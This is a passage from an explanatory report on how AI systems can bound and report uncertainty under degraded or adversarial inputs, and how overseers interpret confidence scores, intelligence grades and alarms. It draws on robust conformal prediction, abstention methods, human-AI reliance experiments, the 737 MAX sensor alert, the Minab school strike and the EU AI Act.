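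This protection makes the sets larger. On ImageNet, with a target of including the right class 90% of the time, an earlier method's sets contained all 1,000 classes, so an overseer would learn nothing from them. Massena and colleagues' sets contained 111 classes on average and included the right one 97.4% of the time. This is a big improvement, but few people could act on a list of 111 possibilities.

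The attacker was also limited to very small changes (ε = 0.02). For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, changing every value by one step on the usual 255-step scale would be about 76 times the limit. A replaced photograph or a forged page is far outside that limit.

Massena and colleagues also offer an alternative that keeps the ordinary, smaller sets and uses separate labelled cases to calculate how far their coverage could fall. The result holds for all values of ε at once. Even published guarantees need checking, since Massena and colleagues found a mathematical mistake in the earlier bound of this kind, from 2022, which a later paper had repeated.

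Some guarantees also depend on randomness. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) presents a method that adds random noise to each input and guarantees coverage on average over that noise. If the noise is fixed, an attacker can push coverage below the guaranteed level.

### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

PQ learning drops the limit on how far inputs can change. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let the test inputs come from any distribution Q, however different from the training distribution P. The system may abstain, and its guarantee is that, with high probability,

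(share of P it rejects) + (share of Q it answers wrongly) ≤ ε

In PQ learning, ε is a target for errors and rejections, not a distance. The system therefore rarely abstains on normal inputs and rarely makes mistakes on the new ones. Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs:

- Train a classifier h in the usual way.
- Search the same family of classifiers for one that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs.
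- Reject every input on which the two disagree.
- Repeat until no such classifier remains.

The method works because the true labelling rule is in the family. If h were still wrong on many accepted test inputs, the true rule would agree with h on all the training examples and disagree on those inputs, so the search could not have ended. The batch is essential against an attacker who repeats one error, because each copy may look normal on its own but a dense cluster of them stands out. A second version of the guarantee covers an attacker who knows the classifier and the algorithm.

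The system may have to reject many inputs to meet this guarantee. The share of Q it rejects is at most the share of P it rejects plus the distance between the two distributions. If an attacker replaces 40% of the inputs, the system may have to reject all of those, and if P and Q don't overlap, it may reject everything. The error rate is a share of all test inputs, including rejected ones, so if the system answers only 2% of inputs and 1% of all inputs get a wrong answer, half its answers are wrong.

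The amount of data needed is another obstacle. For a simple family with a VC dimension of 10 (the largest number of points its classifiers can label in every possible way), a million labelled examples and a million unlabelled ones give limits of about 3.4% for rejections and 6.8% for errors. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula gives no useful limit at realistic sample sizes. If even the best classifier in the family is wrong on 1% of cases, errors and rejections together may be on the order of 10%.

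The most important assumption is that the right answer depends only on the input and does not change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that learning against an adversary is impossible without some relationship between the training and test labels. The assumption is reasonable for deciding whether an image is explicit, but not for deciding whether a cargo manifest is genuine. A forged manifest for weapons parts can be identical to a genuine one for machine parts, so no rule based only on the manifest can classify both correctly.

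### Injected inputs in a stream

Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, study a stream of normal inputs into which an attacker can insert any number of others. After each round, the system learns the right answer. An abstention counts against it only if the input was normal. Unlike an earlier method, theirs does not need to know the distribution of normal inputs in advance.

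For a stream of T inputs, the algorithm limits errors to roughly T^(3a) and needless abstentions to roughly T^(1−a), where the engineer picks a between 0 and 1/3. With a = 1/4, both limits grow as T^(3/4), so the proportions of errors and needless abstentions shrink towards zero as the stream gets longer. These limits leave out some factors, one of which is about 80 for a million inputs. That factor alone raises the limit on abstentions above the number of inputs, so the result only shows what is possible in principle.

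Yu and Blanchard also prove that some trade-off is unavoidable. For any a between 0 and 1, there are cases in which every algorithm makes, on average over T inputs, at least T^a/32 errors or at least T^(1−a)/2 needless abstentions. With a million inputs and a = 1/2, that is at least about 31 errors or 500 needless abstentions.

In general, the guarantee holds only if the attacker chooses the inserted inputs in advance. If the attacker reacts to the system's answers, as a real one probably would, the guarantee covers only certain families of classifiers, such as linear classifiers. It also requires the inserted inputs to be labeled correctly, so again it does not cover the forged manifest.

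*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to tasks that require a series of actions, such as driving. The system follows one learned policy, compares it with a few others that fit the same training demonstrations equally well, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. The work concerns changed surroundings more than attackers. It also counts harm only up to the moment the system stops, although stopping a car on a motorway can cause harm too.

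### What a system can truthfully report

A probability stays calibrated only if inputs with a given score are accurate as often in use as they were in testing, and an attacker can change how often that is. The attacker can use the score to do this, by sending only false manifests that the system rates as 90% likely to be accurate. Recalibrating on past attacks gives the frequency for those attacks, but the next attacker may behave differently.

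The system can still report a bound if somebody is willing to state an assumption. If its answers are right with probability p on genuine inputs, and at most a share m of inputs are false, the probability of a right answer is at least

(1 − m) p

With p = 0.9 and m = 0.2, the bound is 0.72. A system with a threshold of 0.80 would answer if it used 0.9 and abstain if it used the bound. But m is a judgement about an opponent, and an average over many ships may not apply to the one whose owner has a reason to lie. If nobody can defend a value for m, the system can make a conditional statement instead, such as "machine parts, 90% if the manifest is genuine; authenticity not checked".

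Provenance checks establish where data came from and whether anyone has altered them since. A digital signature can show that a port authority issued a manifest, and a signed timestamp can expose an old photograph passed off as new. Neither proves that the content is true. A thermometer near a heater would send correctly signed but misleading readings, and a shipper who lied on the original form would still get a valid signature. Catching these problems requires independent evidence, such as the container's measured weight.

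The system should report the results of such checks in an integrity flag separate from the confidence score. If a missing signature simply lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.6, the overseer could not tell a suspected forgery from a blurred scan, and a sharper scan would fix only the blur. The flag should name the check and distinguish "passed" from "not checked" so that unchecked data does not look verified. Every later output that relies on the data must also carry the flag, because a summary may otherwise omit it, just as it can omit a hedge.

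Converting the flag into a probability would bring back the original problem, because the probability depends on the share of manifests that are forged, which the forgers control. Suppose a check flags 90% of forged manifests and 5% of genuine ones. If 1% of all manifests are forged, about 15% of the flagged ones are forgeries. If 5% are forged, about 49% are. An attacker can also trigger the flag with harmless inputs to flood the reviewers, so the overseer should be told about a sudden rise in flags even if every flagged manifest so far has turned out to be genuine.

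## What overseers are told and what they do with it

Intelligence services have graded the source of a report separately from its content since the 1940s, much as an AI system can keep an integrity flag separate from a confidence score. Researchers have tested how readers interpret these grades. Many of the problems with the grades also arise with displays of AI confidence.

### Grading the source and the content

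The Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses, gives each report a letter for the source and a number for the information:

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
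| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on how often the source has been right before, and the number on how well the claim fits everything else the analyst knows. A trusted informant with an unconfirmed claim might get A3, while a known liar whose claim other sources confirm would get E1. According to US Army guidance reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), an F means only that the source has no reporting history, not that it is unreliable. A newly installed sensor would also start at F.

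Samet's *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (1975) tested how 37 US Army captains understood the grades. They were near the end of an intelligence course and did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. Samet excluded 12 others for incoherent answers, so the results may make the code look better than it is. The table shows the average probability the captains gave that a report with each grade was true.

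| | Source A | Source C | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information 1 | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| Information 2 | 86% | 74% | 56% |
| Information 3 | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| Information 5 | 38% | 25% | 14% |

A one-step change in the number mattered about as much as a two-step change in the letter. The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades but not on what each one meant. One captain took "possibly true" by itself to mean 40%, while another took it to mean 80%.

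The Army manual told officers to judge the source and the information independently. Only ten of the captains treated the two grades as independent, and 24 said they could not truly make the two judgements separately. Samet also cites an earlier field exercise in which fewer than half of the reports had any grades. Of those that did, 87% had a matching letter and number, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2. Some matching is reasonable, because good sources are right more often. But if the officer picks the number by looking at the letter, a reader who combines them counts the same evidence twice.

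Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single probability. That would remove the ambiguity but hide the reason for the doubt. A3 and C2 both averaged 74%, yet they need different checks. An A3 report needs confirmation from a second source, while a C2 report already fits other evidence and the doubt is about its source.

For *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments*, Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) asked 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people to rate reports with various grades. When people rated the same grade twice, their answers agreed best if its letter and number were moderately consistent, and less well if the two contradicted each other or matched completely. Matching grades such as A1 attract the most extreme ratings, which the scoring mildly penalises, and this may partly explain their lower agreement. How likely people were to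 use a report depended consistently on how accurate they thought it was, and not on how trustworthy they thought it was. A source grade may therefore have little effect on a decision unless readers take it into account when they judge accuracy.

### Likelihood and confidence

*Analytic Standards* (2015), from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Likelihood has seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) through "roughly even chance" (45–55%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Confidence is usually high, moderate or low, and analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst might write: "The ship is probably carrying machine parts. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one manifest, which is three weeks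 old."

Under the standard, analysts should also describe whatever affects the quality of their sources, including accuracy, completeness, age and possible deception. These four factors are nearly the same as the ones that make up input quality. Analysts should also distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, a distinction that the false report about the Chinese ship apparently blurred.

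Likelihood and confidence work well as separate scales for probabilities near the middle of the range, but not at the extremes. An even chance with high confidence could describe a coin toss, which no further research will settle, while an even chance with low confidence could mean that nobody has looked into the question yet. The US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) gives the example of a low-confidence judgement that a country will "almost certainly" invade. This makes no sense, because weak evidence can't justify a probability of 95%.

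The university's paper, written around 2019 and later released, describes years of confusion about confidence levels. The 2007 version of the standard required analysts to state their confidence but did not define it, so agencies chose different criteria. Most products seemed to default to "moderate". A chatbot that adds "moderate confidence" to every answer would have the same problem. Some senior readers were also confused when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared together. This led to the rule that the two must be in separate sentences, but the confusion continued after 2015.

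Readers also disagree about what the likelihood terms mean. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

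The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the official range in brackets after the word. Putting the range behind a link or in a pop-up made much less difference, and in a pilot only 4 of 12 people noticed the pop-up. An overseer might easily miss a warning about a blurred image if it appeared only behind a link. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes another experiment, with 1,202 online participants and NATO's scale, in which numerical ranges worked better than words alone, with or without the words beside them.

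### Experiments with AI advice

A confidence score can improve a decision only if the person notices it, relies less on the doubtful answers, and has a better answer in those cases. The last condition is often not met. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people struggled with the same cases as the AI, so its confidence scores did not improve their decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) also cites evidence that confidence scores help people judge when to trust a model but are not enough to improve joint decisions. The same problem arises when an AI defers a blurred photograph to a person who has no other information.

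People's confidence in their own decisions also responds only weakly to the AI's confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 208 participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7. The average was about 5.9 when the AI was highly certain and 5.6 when it was not. It was 5.8 when the AI's advice was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. Both differences were statistically significant, but an overseer who feels only slightly less sure after a warning may well make the same decision. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict made no significant difference to people's confidence.

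People can also rely on an AI too little. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of difficult questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by always accepting its answer. Seeing an explanation then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. The test statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the 1-point drop means little, but the gap between 50% and 76% is large.

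### What miscalibrated scores do

Some researchers have suggested that exaggerated confidence can help. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a 2022 study in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared overconfident.

The experiment with difficult questions suggests how this could happen. The participants' accuracy of 49.8% is what they would have achieved by accepting the AI's answer on a random third of the questions and using their own on the rest. If exaggerated confidence persuaded them to accept the AI's answer on 80% of the questions, their accuracy would rise to 68%. But if degraded inputs cut the AI's accuracy to 20% while the participants' own accuracy stayed at 37%, accepting a third of its answers would give 31%, and accepting 80% would give 23%. Exaggerated confidence helps only when the AI is more accurate than the person, so it does the most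 damage when the input is bad.

In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024), Jingshu Li and colleagues found that miscalibrated confidence scores led people to rely on the AI at the wrong times and make worse decisions. People also found the miscalibration hard to detect. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants how well calibrated the AI was. This helped them notice the problem, but they then relied on the AI too little, and their decisions did not improve.

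*Learning to Trust* (2026) explains that to correct a biased score themselves, people would have to see many predictions and outcomes, work out how often each score is right, and adjust their reliance to match. A person who gets prompt feedback should eventually notice a constant bias, such as predictions scored at 90% being right only 70% of the time. But if those predictions are right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog, the person has to learn a separate correction for each condition and know which one applies. Someone who approves a few military operations a year will never get enough feedback to learn either kind of correction.

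A calibrated score can mislead too. Prospect theory, a model of how people make choices under risk, holds that people usually give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. By Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1992 estimates, people would treat 90% like 71%, and a display would have to show about 99% for them to treat it like 90%. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* adds a correction of this kind to a calibrated model and reports better decisions. But the displayed number is then no longer the actual probability, so an overseer who copies it into a report will mislead the next person.

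### A number, a label, a reason or no recommendation

Suppose a camera with a dirty lens photographs a ship. An AI system identifying the ship could display "tanker, 60%", "tanker, low confidence" or "tanker, camera obscured". It could also display only "camera obscured".

A number is the most precise format, and the experiments with intelligence terms suggest that people understand numbers more consistently than words. But the number may be unreliable if the model writes it itself. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a language model on cases where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it had the option to abstain, and 80% when it rated its certainty as a number. Engineers can instead calculate the number separately and test its calibration.

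Labels and hedges take less effort to read but are vague. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. They apparently became more doubtful of right and wrong answers alike. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports that reactions to a hedge depend heavily on its wording.

Showing uncertainty in more detail isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for individual tokens, for relations within an answer, and for the whole answer. Showing it for each token made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Showing it for relations made them click fewer links and run fewer web searches, although they did not agree with the AI more often. Some may have used the display as a substitute for checking. This is a serious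 risk if the input is wrong, because only an outside check would find the error.

Specific reasons seem more promising. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with an AI and could switch to its answer. The AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether they switched, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The paper also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that showing where and why an AI might fail helped people more than a general account of its reasoning. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

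None of these experiments tested a message such as "camera obscured", so the case for it is partly practical. Like the reason for an abstention, it helps the overseer decide what to do next, such as cleaning the lens. But it doesn't show how much accuracy has dropped, so showing it with the number is probably better than showing either alone.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022) provides the best evidence for withholding the AI's recommendation. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues asked people to judge wildlife photographs that an AI had passed on to them. People were significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but did not see its answer. A doubtful answer can influence people even when it comes with a warning. The experiment does not show whether to withhold the answer when the person also has poor information, since even a doubtful answer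 may then be useful.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of inputs are degraded, and an alarm catches 90% of them but also goes off for 5% of good inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs:

- 100 are degraded. The alarm goes off for 90 of them and misses 10.
- 9,900 are good. The alarm goes off for 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are true, or about 15%. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a degraded input from 1% to 15%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to 0.1%. Checking an alarm may also be worthwhile even though it is probably false. If a check always finds the problem, it is justified whenever the harm from relying on a degraded input would be more than 6.5 times the burden of checking.

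James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995) that most participants roughly matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If 15% of alarms were true, an overseer who did this would check 15% of them. If those were chosen at random, the checks would find about 14 of the 100 degraded inputs, although the alarm had flagged 90 of them.

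Lowering the false alarm rate helps most. For half of the alarms to be true, the rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9%. Another option is to run a second check on the inputs that set off the first. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, about 106 alarms remain, of which 81 (77%) are true. But the two checks together miss 19 degraded inputs, while the first alone misses 10. The second check also removes few false alarms if both respond to the same harmless reflection in the lens.

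If fog degrades half of the inputs, however, 95% of the same system's alarms are true. An overseer who has learned to ignore the alarm on clear days will also ignore it in fog, when it is nearly always right. A display could help by showing how often recent alarms in similar conditions were true, but an attacker who makes the system underconfident could lower that figure.

### An alert that did not work on the 737 MAX

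The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Its MCAS software pushed the nose down when the measured angle was too high, but it used only one sensor at a time. A separate "AOA DISAGREE" alert was supposed to appear for the pilots when the two readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

The alert was meant to be standard on every MAX, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. A US House committee reported in 2020 that more than 80% of the fleet lacked a working alert. Boeing had discovered the error in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in a later update. MCAS then acted on false readings from one sensor in two crashes, which killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018 and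 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019.

Maintenance staff, as well as pilots, needed the missing alert. The Indonesian aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, which landed safely. Indonesian investigators concluded that, without the alert, that crew could not report the disagreement, so maintenance staff lacked a clue that would have helped them find the badly calibrated sensor. The missing alert was not the main cause of the crashes, and a working one might not have saved either aircraft. It would not have shown the pilots which sensor was faulty or stopped MCAS, and they already had several other warnings to deal with.

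Boeing later changed MCAS to compare the two sensors and stay inactive if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. This form of abstention protects the aircraft even if nobody reads the alert in time.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016.

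If the target file still described the building as part of the base, it was at least nine years out of date. A model's confidence might still have been high, because an old image would have correctly shown the building inside the perimeter. The overseer would have needed to see the date of the information or a newer image.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The analyst's missed note, mentioned earlier, was one of those warnings. The military was using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders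 can't establish whether Maven displayed the age of the information, or whether anyone who approved the strike saw the note.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act does not explicitly require a system to tell its overseer that a particular input is poor. For high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, it comes close in several places:

- **Instructions (Article 13).** The provider must state the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it and, where appropriate, give specifications for the input data.
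- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The design must let people understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.
- **Accuracy and robustness (Article 15).** The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must have protection against manipulated inputs where appropriate.

A note in the manual that accuracy is lower in fog would help meet the first requirement, but the overseer would still have to notice the fog. One could argue that Article 14 implies a live warning, because people can't watch for anomalies in inputs they never see, but the article doesn't explicitly require one.

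These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a military targeting system.

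The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance rather than law, asks developers seeking approval to monitor whether inputs stay within the limits for which they have established the model's performance, and to alert users when inputs fall outside those limits. It also asks for an indication of how reliable the output is. The input monitoring would cover a camera blinded by glare, but could miss an outdated or forged input that is within every limit.

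The US intelligence standard calls for the most complete description of input quality, including age and possible deception. But it was written for analysts' reports, and most of its wording on sources uses "should." A chatbot's draft meets the standard only if someone adds the missing descriptions before the report goes out.

In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) calls for military AI systems that make uncertainty visible. Pfaff points out that past reliability is the least useful guide when a system proposes plans or predicts an enemy's intentions, because nobody can check the answer in advance. Calibration is also hard to measure in these cases. But the age and origin of the data behind a plan can often be checked, so they are especially useful to report.

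In 2023, Reed's *Uncertainty Quantification* proposed a US military standard that would attach an uncertainty figure to every piece of data, even the fault codes from an F-16. Systems using the data would then calculate the uncertainty of their own outputs from these figures. Commanders would set thresholds for action. In Reed's example, a system that identifies spacecraft could update the official catalogue automatically if it was more than 95% certain. Between 75% and 95%, it could look for a match in signals intelligence that was itself more than 75% certain, or ask a person to check.

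If two independent sources agree and are each 75% certain, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, together they justify 90% certainty, which is still below the threshold for an automatic update. If both rely on the same original report, they justify only 75%. The data would therefore need a record of their origin as well as a certainty figure.

Reed acknowledges that most of the uncertainty figures do not exist yet, that they are expensive to produce, and that calculating them for a whole campaign may take too much computing power. In very complex systems, the combined uncertainty might also become too large to be useful. Reed argues that the figures would still show operators which inputs contribute most to it.
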